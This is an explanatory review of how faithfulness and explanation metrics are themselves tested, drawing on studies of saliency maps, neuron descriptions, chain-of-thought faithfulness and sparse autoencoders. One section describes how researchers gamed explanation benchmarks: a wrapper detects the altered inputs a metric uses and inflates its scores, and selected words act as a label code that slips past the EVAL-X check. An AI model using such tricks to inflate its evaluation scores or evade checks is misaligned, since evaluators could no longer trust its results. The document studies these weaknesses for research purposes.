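On average over all four datasets, the two stability metrics and the two randomisation metrics did best. Hedström and colleagues suggest that this is because these metrics already involve some randomness, such as repeated random changes to the image. The two metrics that measure how simple a map is did worst. Pixel-flipping, a deletion metric, had the highest score on ImageNet, but its lead over most of the others was small compared with the variation between runs.

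Faithfulness correlation did badly mainly because its rankings were unstable. On ImageNet, its results were close to chance. In the input test, it scored 0.52, 0.55, 0.34 and 0.47 on the four criteria, while a metric that returned a new random number each time would score about 0.5, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The 0.33 reflects that, with three methods to rank, each keeps its rank by chance a third of the time. On the digit images, its scores responded to disruption, but its rankings were still near chance, with 19% of ranks unchanged compared with 17% expected by chance. The metric picks its pixels at random and, in this study, also replaced them with random values, so much of the instability may come from its own random draws.

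The randomisation test, used here as a metric, was not very stable either. On MNIST, minor disturbances changed between a quarter and a third of the ranks it gave.

### What the combined score rewards

No metric came close to the maximum of 1, which the scale makes almost impossible to reach. If scores before and after a disturbance differ only by chance, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A metric with any random fluctuation therefore gets about 0.5 for stable scores, regardless of the fluctuation's size. Even a tiny shift in a consistent direction leads to a lower result, since a statistical test on enough images will detect it. The complexity metric got 0.009 for stable scores in the input test on MNIST, although no method changed rank.

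To check their framework, Hedström and colleagues ran it on two deliberately bad metrics. One always returned the same set of scores regardless of its inputs. It scored 1 for stability and 0 for reactivity, as it should, but these average to an MC of 0.5, which is higher than faithfulness correlation's score on ImageNet. The four separate numbers are therefore more informative than the average.

They also help to explain the pointing game's poor results. In the model test on MNIST, it behaved exactly like the metric that ignores its inputs. Hedström and colleagues attribute the weak reactivity of such metrics to the size of the region that counts as the object. This region covers about 35% of a typical MNIST image, so even a meaningless map can easily have its most important pixel inside it. On the digits pasted onto photographs, where the region covers 25%, the pointing game reached an MC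 of 0.873 in the input test but only 0.502 in the model test, so the size of the region can't be the whole explanation.

A metric can also get credit when its scores change in the wrong direction. In the model test on ImageNet, max-sensitivity got 1.0 for whether its scores changed but 0.02 for whether they got worse. Nearly every map had become more stable after the network was disrupted, so the metric gave it a better score.

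This may not be an error, because disrupting a network does not necessarily make an explanation of it worse. In the two-feature example, the gradient changed along with the weights and described the new model as accurately as it had the old one. An ideal metric of faithfulness would give both explanations the top score, and MetaQuantus would count the unchanged score as a failure to react. Hedström and colleagues partly allow for this, since they do not expect even good metrics to get 1 on the check that scores worsen after disruption.

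They also used MetaQuantus to choose settings for faithfulness correlation. Among 12 combinations of replacement value and number of pixels, replacing 102 pixels at a time with the average value was best, but the 12 MC scores were similar. They contrast this with earlier studies in which such settings mattered a lot. The findings are compatible, because two settings can be equally reliable and still rank explanation methods in opposite orders, as replacement with zero and with the average did in the two-feature example.

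### The "pets" neuron

It is much clearer how the score should change if the tester damages the explanation itself. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* for short descriptions of what makes a neuron active. They showed that almost all existing metrics for such descriptions compare two lists with one entry per input. One list contains the neuron's activations, and the other records whether the described concept is present.

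Their introductory example is a neuron that responds only to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the activations are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Three common metrics are:

- **Recall:** of the inputs that activate the neuron, the share that contain the concept.
- **Precision:** of the inputs that contain the concept, the share that activate the neuron.
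- **Intersection over union (IoU):** the number of inputs with both the concept and an activation, divided by the number with at least one of them.

| Description | Concept labels | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

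The correct description, "pet", has the same recall as "animal", which is too general, and the same precision as "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for all three alternatives.

The weakness of recall matters because people use recall without calling it that. A common way to evaluate a description is to show human raters the images that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall. It saves work because nobody has to label the images that leave the neuron inactive, but a description that is too broad, such as "animal", would get a perfect score.

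### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. Both start from the concept labels of a correct description and damage them at random:

- **Missing-labels test:** each 1 in the list becomes 0 with probability 0.5. The damaged list represents a description that is too specific.
- **Extra-labels test:** enough randomly chosen 0s become 1s to double the number of 1s, on average. The damaged list represents a description that is too general.

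The score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a metric if this happened for more than 90% of neurons in each test. They used real neurons from eight settings, including image classifiers and the language model GPT-2, and simulated ideal neurons whose activations match a concept perfectly. The share of inputs that activated a simulated neuron ranged from about half to one in 10,000.

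Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU and AUPRC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The next table shows how often the score fell for these five and some of the others, first for real neurons and then for ideal ones.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
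| Cosine similarity | 99% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| F1-score | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| IoU | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Recall | 99% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Precision | 46% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| AUC | 95% / 100% | 59% / 60% |
| Accuracy | 24% / 60% | 70% / 70% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% / 100% | 60% / 44% |

Some of the five passing metrics are closely related. F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two always rank descriptions in the same order. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average from its values.

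The averages also hide a failure on the final layer of a network that classifies places. When labels were missing, F1 and IoU fell in only 57% of cases there, and AUPRC in 84%. Correlation fell in at least 97% of cases in every setting. For hidden neurons, whose function nobody knows, Oikarinen and colleagues took the concept with the highest IoU as the correct description, which gives IoU an advantage in those settings because any other real concept would have scored lower by definition.

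### Why rare concepts cause failures

Most failures happen because the concept labels and the neuron's activations are both 0 on almost every input. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and a description fits it perfectly. If we label the concept as present on 10 more inputs, half of the positive labels are wrong. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. Accuracy, the share of inputs where label and activation agree, only falls to 0.999. AUC, the chance that an active input has a higher concept value than an inactive one, only falls to 0.9995.

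Accuracy and AUC passed both tests on ideal neurons when concepts were present on at least a tenth of the inputs, and failed only when concepts became much rarer. Real neurons often respond to rare concepts, and researchers train SAEs to have rarely active features, so a metric that works only for common concepts is a poor choice for either.

Correlation can also fail if the tester chooses the inputs badly. Running a language model on every input takes a lot of compute, so several well-known evaluations of neurons and SAE features use a small sample of the inputs that activate the neuron most, plus some random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this approach with 25 inputs of each kind. Correlation then failed the extra-labels test, because the sample rarely contains inputs that would reveal the mistake.

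If the extra labels fall on 1% of inputs, 25 random inputs have a 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, chance of including at least one of them. In the simulation, the score fell in 22.6% of cases. If the extra labels fall on 0.1% of inputs, the chance is 2.5%, and the score fell in 2.7% of cases. When the score does not fall, a description that is far too general gets the same score as a perfect one.

Oversampling the highest activations is not wrong in itself. Oikarinen and colleagues note that weighting the inputs by how likely they were to be sampled can correct for it. One can also combine two biased metrics. For example, one could use human raters to measure recall on the images with the highest activations, measure precision on newly generated images, and combine the results with F1.

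### Neurons with a known function

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether the metrics gave correct neuron–description pairs higher scores than incorrect ones. They used neurons whose function is known, mostly in the final layer of a network, where each neuron stands for one class or one word fragment, and scored every neuron with every description. They again summarised the results with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one and close to 0 for guessing.

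Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored highest (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Correlation computed on top and random inputs scored 0.66, slightly below recall (0.67). Passing the first tests did not clearly separate high-scoring metrics from low-scoring ones, since precision failed the missing-labels test and still scored 0.80.

The differences between metrics depend heavily on which wrong descriptions are available. Almost any metric can be used to distinguish "goldfish" from "espresso", but only some can be used to distinguish "goldfish" from "fish". When Oikarinen and colleagues scored 1,000 ImageNet neurons against the 1,000 class names, using the true labels, recall and correlation both got more than 0.99. After they added 400 broader categories, with a neuron for each, correlation still got 0.94, but recall fell to 0.08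 and correlation on top and random inputs fell to 0.44.

The ranking may not carry over to other neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that final-layer neurons could differ systematically from the hidden neurons that researchers most want to explain. A hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so there may be no short description that fits it well.

### Mistakes that are not random

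Both label tests damage a description at random, but people and language models make systematic mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, replacing a concept with a narrower or broader one. The five metrics that had passed with random damage passed again. Oikarinen and colleagues call the results essentially identical to the earlier ones, but the scores of some failing metrics changed a lot. For example, the score for balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, rose from 0% to 65% in the extra-labels test.

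Even correlation can be higher for a worse description if its errors depend on activation strength. Suppose that, out of 1,000 texts, a feature has an activation of 10 on ten legal texts, 1 on a hundred texts about sport, and 0 on the rest. The description "legal texts or sport" covers every text that activates the feature and has a correlation of 0.55 with the activations. Removing half of its labels at random lowers the correlation to about 0.38, so the metric passes the missing-labels test. But removing all the sport labels raises the correlation to 0.96, so the description "legal texts" scores higher even though it misses 100 of the 110 texts that activate the feature.

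Whether this is a mistake depends on how the explanation will be used. "Legal texts" may be enough for someone who wants to know what activates the feature strongly, but someone who plans to switch the feature off also needs to know about sport.

Cosine similarity has a fault that neither label test reveals. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of neurons in a network that classifies birds. This doesn't change the information a neuron passes to the next layer, which could subtract the constant. The other metrics were unaffected, but cosine similarity's result in the experiment with known functions fell from 0.90 to 0.04. This is because cosine similarity rates a neuron that is never at zero as similar to any concept that is nearly always present.

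### Better scores for the same explanations

Adding a constant to the activations changed the score, although it should not have. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately looked for another modification that would do this. They raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for text classifiers without altering the classifiers' predictions or explanations on ordinary texts.

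Both metrics run the model on incomplete texts, which are easy to recognise because they don't read like normal writing. Hsia and colleagues trained a second model to tell whether a text is complete, consists only of the words an explanation selected, or lacks those words. They then built a wrapper around the original classifier that works as follows:

1. If the text is complete, the wrapper returns the original classifier's output.
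2. If the text contains only the selected words, it returns a confidence of 1 in the predicted label.
3. If the selected words are missing, it returns a confidence of 0 in that label.

In their example, a classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive. Without the selected words, its confidence is 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 40% to 0, and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest possible value for this review.

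On a set of film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention (the weights a language model gives to different words) from 0.18 to 0.89. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.03 to 0.73. Sufficiency improved less on average, because the original classifiers were already confident when they saw only the selected words. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, randomly chosen words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 with the wrapper, while LIME, the best real method without it, reached 0.31.

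These scores are correct in a narrow sense, since the wrapped classifier does lose all confidence when the selected words are missing. But it does so only on texts that no user would submit, so the scores don't show how it classifies a complete review. The result is most damaging for benchmarks where developers submit their own models along with the explanations. Comparing several explanation methods on one fixed model is safer, provided nobody has trained the model to do well on the metric. Other metrics that run the model on altered inputs, such as deletion, insertion and infidelity, may have the same weakness.

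MetaQuantus would probably miss this fault, because it disturbs images and weights at random, while Hsia and colleagues chose the change that would help the score most. A developer who tries to maximise a metric also searches for such changes, perhaps without meaning to. Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark should withstand this, since it is meant to make people try to improve their scores.

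They also tested EVAL-X, a metric designed to catch a different trick, in which a system that chooses words and then classifies the text from those words alone can use them as a code, for example by selecting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". EVAL-X gives the selected words to a separate model, trained on texts with random words missing, and checks whether that model can still predict the right label, which a full stop would not help it do.

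Hsia and colleagues got round this by choosing words typical of the predicted label in the training data, without using any information about how the classifier had chosen that label. With ten words per film review, the separate model was right 84% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on the full reviews. They count only a drop of more than 10% as detection, so EVAL-X did not detect the code. The selected words may be good evidence that a review is positive, but EVAL-X cannot show whether the classifier used them.

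## Checking both against explanations known to be right or wrong

Hsia and colleagues raised a metric's scores without changing the classifier's predictions, but they could not say which words the classifier had relied on, because nobody can do that for an ordinary trained model. Researchers therefore train or edit some models so that they know the correct explanation of the output in advance.

A case where the right explanation is known can test either a method or a metric. Suppose a network labels an image 1 if it contains a large white box and 0 otherwise, whatever letters appear in it. To test an explanation method, one applies it to the network and checks whether the resulting map marks the box. One can test a metric without an explanation method by drawing two maps by hand, one marking the box and one marking a letter, and checking whether the first gets the better score. Oikarinen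 and colleagues tested metrics in a similar way on neurons of known function, and other researchers test sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features.

### Images labelled by a known rule

Early constructed tests for saliency maps used networks that rely on a single image feature. For the 2019 benchmark BAM, Yang and Kim combined the object from one photograph with the background from another, so they knew which of the two a correct map should mark. Zhou and colleagues (2022) altered images so they knew how one artificial feature affected the prediction.

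Real networks may combine several clues. A network might recognise a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove, for example, and a correct map would then leave out the bat. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a simplified version of such situations, called SMERF. Their images are 64 pixels wide and high, with a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10×10 pixels and a small box of 4×4 pixels. They proceeded as follows:

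1. They generated images for all 12 combinations of objects (no letter, A or B, with or without each box).
2. They labelled the images by a fixed rule, leaving out combinations for which the rule gave no label.
3. They trained a convolutional network on these images and tested it on new images of every combination. By comparing images that differed in only one object, they could verify which objects changed the prediction.
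4. They derived from the rule which objects a map should mark in each image and which it should avoid.

They used seven rules. In one, the label depends only on the large box, and in another, only on the letter. A third gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. In the other four, the presence of one box determines whether the label depends on the other box or on the letter.

Kim and colleagues tested ten saliency methods, including most of those in the 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues. They scored each map by the intersection over union (IoU) of the highlighted pixels and the correct area, and counted an IoU above 0.5 as correct. On the simple rules, most methods did reasonably well on average, though every method failed on some type of image. Results got worse as the images contained more objects, even under the same rule. On the complex rules, no method reached an IoU of 0.5.

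This is a low threshold. When both boxes determine the label, the correct area has 100 + 16 = 116 pixels, so a map that covered the large box exactly and missed the small one would have an IoU of 100/116, or 0.86. The methods often made the more basic mistake of highlighting irrelevant objects. Their maps also looked alike for networks that had learnt different rules, so a user could not have worked out the rule from the map.

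The gradient and GradCAM were among the ten methods. Both had passed the randomisation test, but they can still highlight the wrong thing, as explanation C did in the two-feature example.

Kim and colleagues got similar and generally worse results when they put natural photographs in the background, which suggests that the methods don't fail just because the images are artificial. The black background may have helped some methods, since integrated gradients with a black baseline, for instance, cannot highlight black pixels.

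The correct saliency map is not always obvious, even when the labeling rule is known. If the label is 1 only when both boxes are present, an image with just the large box gets a 0 because the small box is missing. A saliency map cannot highlight a missing object, and it is debatable whether it should highlight the large box instead. In this case, Kim and colleagues left the large box off both the list of objects to highlight and the list of objects to avoid.

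### Diagnosticity

For metrics, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) proposed a measure called diagnosticity. It is the probability that a metric F gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

D(F) = P(F(u) > F(v) | u is more faithful than v).

Researchers estimate diagnosticity as the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly, usually counting a tie as half. If a metric orders six of ten pairs correctly, gets two wrong and ties the other two, its diagnosticity is (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7. Random scores give 0.5 on average. A value far below 0.5 means the metric tends to score the wrong explanation higher.

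Diagnosticity depends on where the unfaithful explanations come from. Chan and colleagues used random importance scores, which differ from a real method's output in many ways unrelated to faithfulness. For images, a metric that measured only smoothness would score almost any real map above random noise and get a diagnosticity close to 1. It would also score an edge detector's map above the noise. High diagnosticity on such pairs shows that a metric can detect noise, but users normally have to choose between explanations that all look sensible.

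Random scores also have no good counterpart for explanations in words, since nobody would mistake a random string of words for an explanation.

### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) produce unfaithful explanations that are as sensible as the faithful ones. They edit one language model in two ways, so that both versions give the same answer for different reasons.

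Their example is the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" They edit one version of the model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital, so both should answer "no". The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the Berlin version but not to the London version, and the reverse is true of the London explanation. To test a metric, one scores both explanations on the Berlin version and checks whether the Berlin explanation scores higher.

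The two explanations have the same form and are equally false, so neither style nor truth shows which should score higher. One can also repeat the test on the London version, where the order of the scores should reverse. A metric that always scored the Berlin sentence higher would be right on one version and wrong on the other, giving it a diagnosticity of 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks:

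- **FactCheck:** yes-or-no questions such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", with one version edited to make her a researcher and the other a lawyer.
- **Analogy:** questions such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to _". One version can use the fact that both cities are capitals. In the other, the edit has changed some capitals, so that only the weaker relation "is a city in" still works.
- **Object Counting:** questions such as how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2 in both versions, because the edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture.
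- **Multi-hop:** questions that take several steps, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. Eastwood has seven, and Baldwin has three in one version and four in the other.

In the main experiments, the researchers edited the model by adding the new fact to the prompt. They wrote the explanations themselves or generated them with templates and another model. They did not use the edited model's own explanations because those might not mention the new fact, and the researchers would then not know which explanation was faithful.

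### The scores of six metrics

They tested six metrics on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four are the damage metrics that Sun and colleagues also used in FaithMATE: cutting the reasoning short (Early Answering), replacing it with dots (Filler Tokens), inserting a mistake (Adding Mistakes) and rewording it (Paraphrasing). Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares how much each word of the prompt contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It has separate versions for explanations written before and after the answer, so the table has seven rows. Each row gives the diagnosticity for Qwen first, then for Gemma.

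| Metric | FactCheck | Object Counting | Multi-hop | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.810 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.534 / 0.859 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.590 / 0.639 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 |
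| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.318 / 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.345 / 0.898 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 | 0.501 / 0.501 |

Of the 56 scores, 20 are within 0.05 of chance and 15 are below 0.5. Filler Tokens is the only metric that beat chance on every task with both models, and Zaman and Srivastava call it the most reliable overall.

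Simulatability scored about 0.5 everywhere because it is too coarse. For a single question, the smaller model's prediction is either right or wrong, so the two explanations usually get the same score and the pair counts as a tie.

The damage metrics had the same problem in their original yes-or-no form, which records only whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava also computed a continuous form, the fall in the model's confidence in its answer. (For Paraphrasing, where a fall is bad, they subtracted it from 1.) If the answer stays the same but confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when one explanation is damaged and from 0.80 to 0.60 when the other is, the yes-or-no form gives a tie, while the continuous form gives 0.35 and 0.20. With Qwen, the continuous form had higher diagnosticity in 12 of 16 comparisons. For Filler Tokens on FactCheck, it raised diagnosticity from 0.500 to 0.828.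 Three of the four exceptions were for Paraphrasing.

### Why Filler Tokens came first

Filler Tokens may succeed partly because of how the test pairs explanations. The metric scores an explanation by taking the model's confidence in its answer after the explanation and subtracting its confidence in that answer after the filler. If the same filler replaces both the faithful and the unfaithful explanation, and the model gives the same answer after both, the same number is subtracted from both scores. The metric then ranks the two explanations only by how confident they make the model.

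In the original version, three dots replace each character, so the filler's length varies with the explanation and p₀ does not cancel out exactly. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole explanation with one short filler. Diagnosticity for Qwen on FactCheck rose from 0.828 to 0.948, and was the same for dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs and paragraph marks. They attribute the improvement to the more natural replacement. The cancellation of p₀ would account for it more simply, and would also account for the identical results.

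This weakens the case for the metric. In the main experiments, the faithful explanation repeats a fact from the prompt and the unfaithful one contradicts it, so it is not surprising that the model is more confident after the faithful one. In ordinary use, a model writes one chain of reasoning per question, and the Filler Tokens score depends on how much more confident the model is with that reasoning than without it. The paired test hardly examines this difference, because p₀ is nearly the same for both explanations.

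### Whether the edits worked

The labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are correct only if the edit changed the model's reasoning. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared the perplexity of the two explanations under the edited model, a measure of how unlikely the model rates each text. The faithful explanation should have lower perplexity. It did for nearly all pairs in FactCheck, for fewer in Multi-hop and Object Counting, and for less than half in Analogy, probably because the edits there conflicted with well-known facts about capital cities. They therefore call the Analogy results unreliable, so the highest score for CC-SHAP before the answer, 0.939, should not count in its favour.

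Perplexity is also a weak check when the edit is a sentence in the prompt. A model will assign a higher probability to a sentence if the prompt already states the same fact, whether or not the model uses that fact to answer the question.

They repeated the test on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that writes the new fact into the model's weights, and separately with explanations that the edited models wrote themselves. In another experiment, they used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 in three sizes, again with edits in the prompt. The diagnosticity of Filler Tokens varied widely:

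| Condition | FactCheck | Object Counting | Multi-hop | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, Qwen 7B | 0.828 | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.561 |
| Edits to the weights | 0.498 | 0.496 | not tested | 0.768 |
| Explanations by the edited models | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.507 | 0.495 |
| Instruction-tuned, 7B | 0.578 | 0.663 | 0.640 | 0.934 |
| Instruction-tuned, 32B | 0.692 | 0.942 | 0.500 | 0.358 |
| Instruction-tuned, 72B | 0.538 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.218 |

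The FactCheck score is low with edits to the weights because far fewer of those edits worked. On Object Counting, however, edits to the weights worked better than edits in the prompt, and Filler Tokens still fell to chance. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method makes little difference overall, since the averages over the tasks differed significantly only on FactCheck, but the method does matter for the metric they recommend.

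With the models' own explanations, Paraphrasing came first and Filler Tokens was near chance on all four tasks. Some of these labels are probably wrong, because the explanations for Analogy and Object Counting often did not reflect the edits. Zaman and Srivastava do not report this problem for FactCheck, where Filler Tokens' score fell from 0.828 to 0.485, so the metric may work only on explanations written for the test.

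### Whether the model took another route

An edit can succeed without the model using the edited fact. Being a researcher doesn't prevent anyone from being a singer, so a model that answers "no" to the question about Rihanna may be reacting only to the presence of a new fact about her occupation. A model may also answer that Baldwin has fewer children than Eastwood without distinguishing between three and four.

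One of the paper's printed examples is more clearly wrong. The question is whether *The Hunger Games* was the favourite book of the writer P. G. Wodehouse. In the edited version, Wodehouse died in 1978, and the supposedly faithful explanation is that the book came out in 2008, after his death. The model still gave "yes" a probability of 59%, and this explanation can't be the reason for that answer because it supports "no".

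The model may also not use the written explanation at all. In an example from Object Counting, either Qwen or Gemma was 85% confident in the right answer with the explanation and 95% confident when dots replaced it, so it evidently could get the answer from the prompt alone.

Whether this makes the explanation unfaithful depends on the definition. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call reasoning faithful only if the question affects the answer through the reasoning alone:

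p(y | z, x) = p(y | x),

where z is the question, x the written reasoning and y the answer. A model that reads the answer off the prompt violates this condition, even if its reasoning states the right fact. Zaman and Srivastava's labels instead depend on whether the explanation states the fact that the model is supposed to have used.

The two definitions lead to different judgments of a metric. If the model ignores both explanations in a pair, a damage metric gives both a score of about zero. This is correct under the definition in *CASE*, because the answer depends on neither explanation, but it counts as a tie in the diagnosticity test. A score near chance may therefore mean that the metric measures something other than what the labels record. This does not explain scores far below chance. With the instruction-tuned models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, Paraphrasing scored 0.117 and 0.137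 on Object Counting, so it usually gave the unfaithful explanation the higher score.

### Labels from people and earlier studies

Researchers can also take labels from people or from earlier research instead of constructing cases. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) names the lack of expert-verified labels as an obstacle to evaluating unfaithful reasoning. Experts can check whether reasoning is coherent and supports the answer, but they cannot see the computation behind it, so their labels may reflect plausibility more than faithfulness.

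*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests whether new metrics rank two models in the expected order. That order comes from labels for what the models put into words, and the metrics don't use those labels. Every metric gave the two models significantly different scores, but one, which measures how necessary the reasoning is to the answer, ranked them in the wrong order. That metric would have passed a test that checked only for a difference.

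The expected order is open to dispute. A common test adds a hint to the prompt and counts the chain of thought as unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that affected the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that such a chain of thought may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text leaves out much of what a model computes. They report that many of the rejected chains of thought scored as faithful on other metrics, more than half in some models. This is limited support for their view, because the other metrics need checking too.

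Labels taken from earlier work can also make a check circular. Circuits are the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task, and researchers have tested automatic methods for finding them by checking whether the methods recover the circuits described in earlier papers. But *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* points out that the measured faithfulness of those circuits depends heavily on details of the experiment. If a new method finds a different circuit, the error may therefore be in the earlier circuit.

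### Tasks whose answers reveal the steps

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) uses tasks designed so that the final answer shows which intermediate results the model must have computed. This avoids both edits and human judgement.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt lists a different code word for every number from 1 to 50 and asks for the word that belongs to 6 × 7. If the model gives the word for 42, it has almost certainly computed 42, because a random guess would be right only one time in 50. If its written reasoning gives the product as 41, that step is unfaithful. Labeling it requires only the answer and the written reasoning, so nobody has to look inside the model or judge whether the reasoning sounds convincing.

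The BonaFide benchmark contains 3,066 chains of reasoning from ten models on 13 tasks, with faithfulness labels for whole chains and for individual steps. Most of the prominent faithfulness metrics tested on it had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is chance, and they did worse on longer chains. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. The best results were 0.70 for whole chains and 0.59 for single steps, from two different metrics. Neither metric kept its advantage in other settings, and both required a lot of computation.

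AUROC resembles diagnosticity, but the two chains it compares can come from different questions. A metric's scores therefore have to be comparable across questions, and a common term such as p₀ no longer cancels out. This setup is closer to ordinary use, where a person has one chain and wants to know whether to trust it. The difference may also help explain why the results are less encouraging than the best scores in Zaman and Srivastava's test.

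The design also has limits. In the invented example, the answer shows that the model computed 42, but not whether it multiplied, added 6 seven times or remembered the result, so a chain describing any of these routes would fit equally well. The approach also works only when each intermediate result leads to a different answer, which isn't true of many decisions that people want explained. For example, a model that rejects a loan application could give the same "no" for dozens of reasons.

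### From constructed cases to ordinary models

A failure on a constructed case is usually more informative than a success. If a saliency method can't find two white boxes on a black background, we have little reason to trust it on a medical scan, where the network may combine many more features. Finding the boxes, however, would not show that the method works on the scan. The same applies to metrics, provided the labels are right and the metric is meant to measure what the labels record.

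Varying the model partly tests how far a metric's success carries over. The results for Filler Tokens carried over poorly even within one family of models. Its diagnosticity on FactCheck was 0.578 with the instruction-tuned 7B model, compared with 0.828 with the version in the main test. On Object Counting, the metric did much better with the larger models than with the 7B model, while on Multi-hop it fell to chance at 32B and recovered at 72B. Zaman and Srivastava found no consistent trend with model size for any of the four metrics they tested this way.

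Researchers have nevertheless begun to rely on these results for ordinary models. Wang and colleagues trained language models to depend more on their written reasoning, and measured the effect with Filler Tokens and Early Answering because Zaman and Srivastava had found them among the most reliable metrics. As they describe it, their Filler Tokens metric records whether the answer changes, which is the yes-or-no form that had a diagnosticity between 0.444 and 0.500 for Qwen. Their Early Answering metric cuts the reasoning after each sentence, whereas Zaman and Srivastava kept only the first third of the text.

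Wang and colleagues added two metrics, which change the reasoning or the question and check whether the answer changes, and report an average relative improvement of 37% over the best competing methods. Their training directly rewards answers that follow from the reasoning, so the scores may well show that the answers now depend more on the text. That is the right thing to measure under their own definition of faithfulness, but Zaman and Srivastava's test can't confirm that the metrics measure it, because its labels use a different definition and it examined different versions of the metrics.

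## Random baselines in language-model interpretability

Benchmarks like BonaFide only cover tasks designed to reveal the right explanation. Random baselines can be used on ordinary language models because the tester doesn't need to know the ground truth. The tester replaces a model, method or explanation with something random or uninformative and checks whether the real one scores better. Much of the recent work concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose features usually have no known correct description.

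### How a feature gets a description and a score

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a vector x of the language model's activations into a long list of feature activations z, almost all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from one direction d per feature:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant vector.

In auto-interpretability scoring, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and a scoring model uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. In simulation, the scoring model predicts the activation of every token (a word or word fragment). In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens fit the description. If the description is "the name Stark", a text that mentions Tony Stark should pass in detection, but in fuzzing it should pass only if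 "Stark" is the marked token. Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation because they don't need a prediction for every token.

All three scores measure how well the description predicts when the feature is active. They do not measure whether the language model uses the feature, or whether it learnt the feature in training.

### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of the 2018 randomisation test to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

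- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomised, including embeddings:** random numbers replace all the weights. They have the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- **Re-randomised, excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matching weights at the output.
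- **Step 0:** the model as it was before training.
- **Control:** the trained model, but every token gets a new random vector each time it occurs. The input then contains no information about the text.

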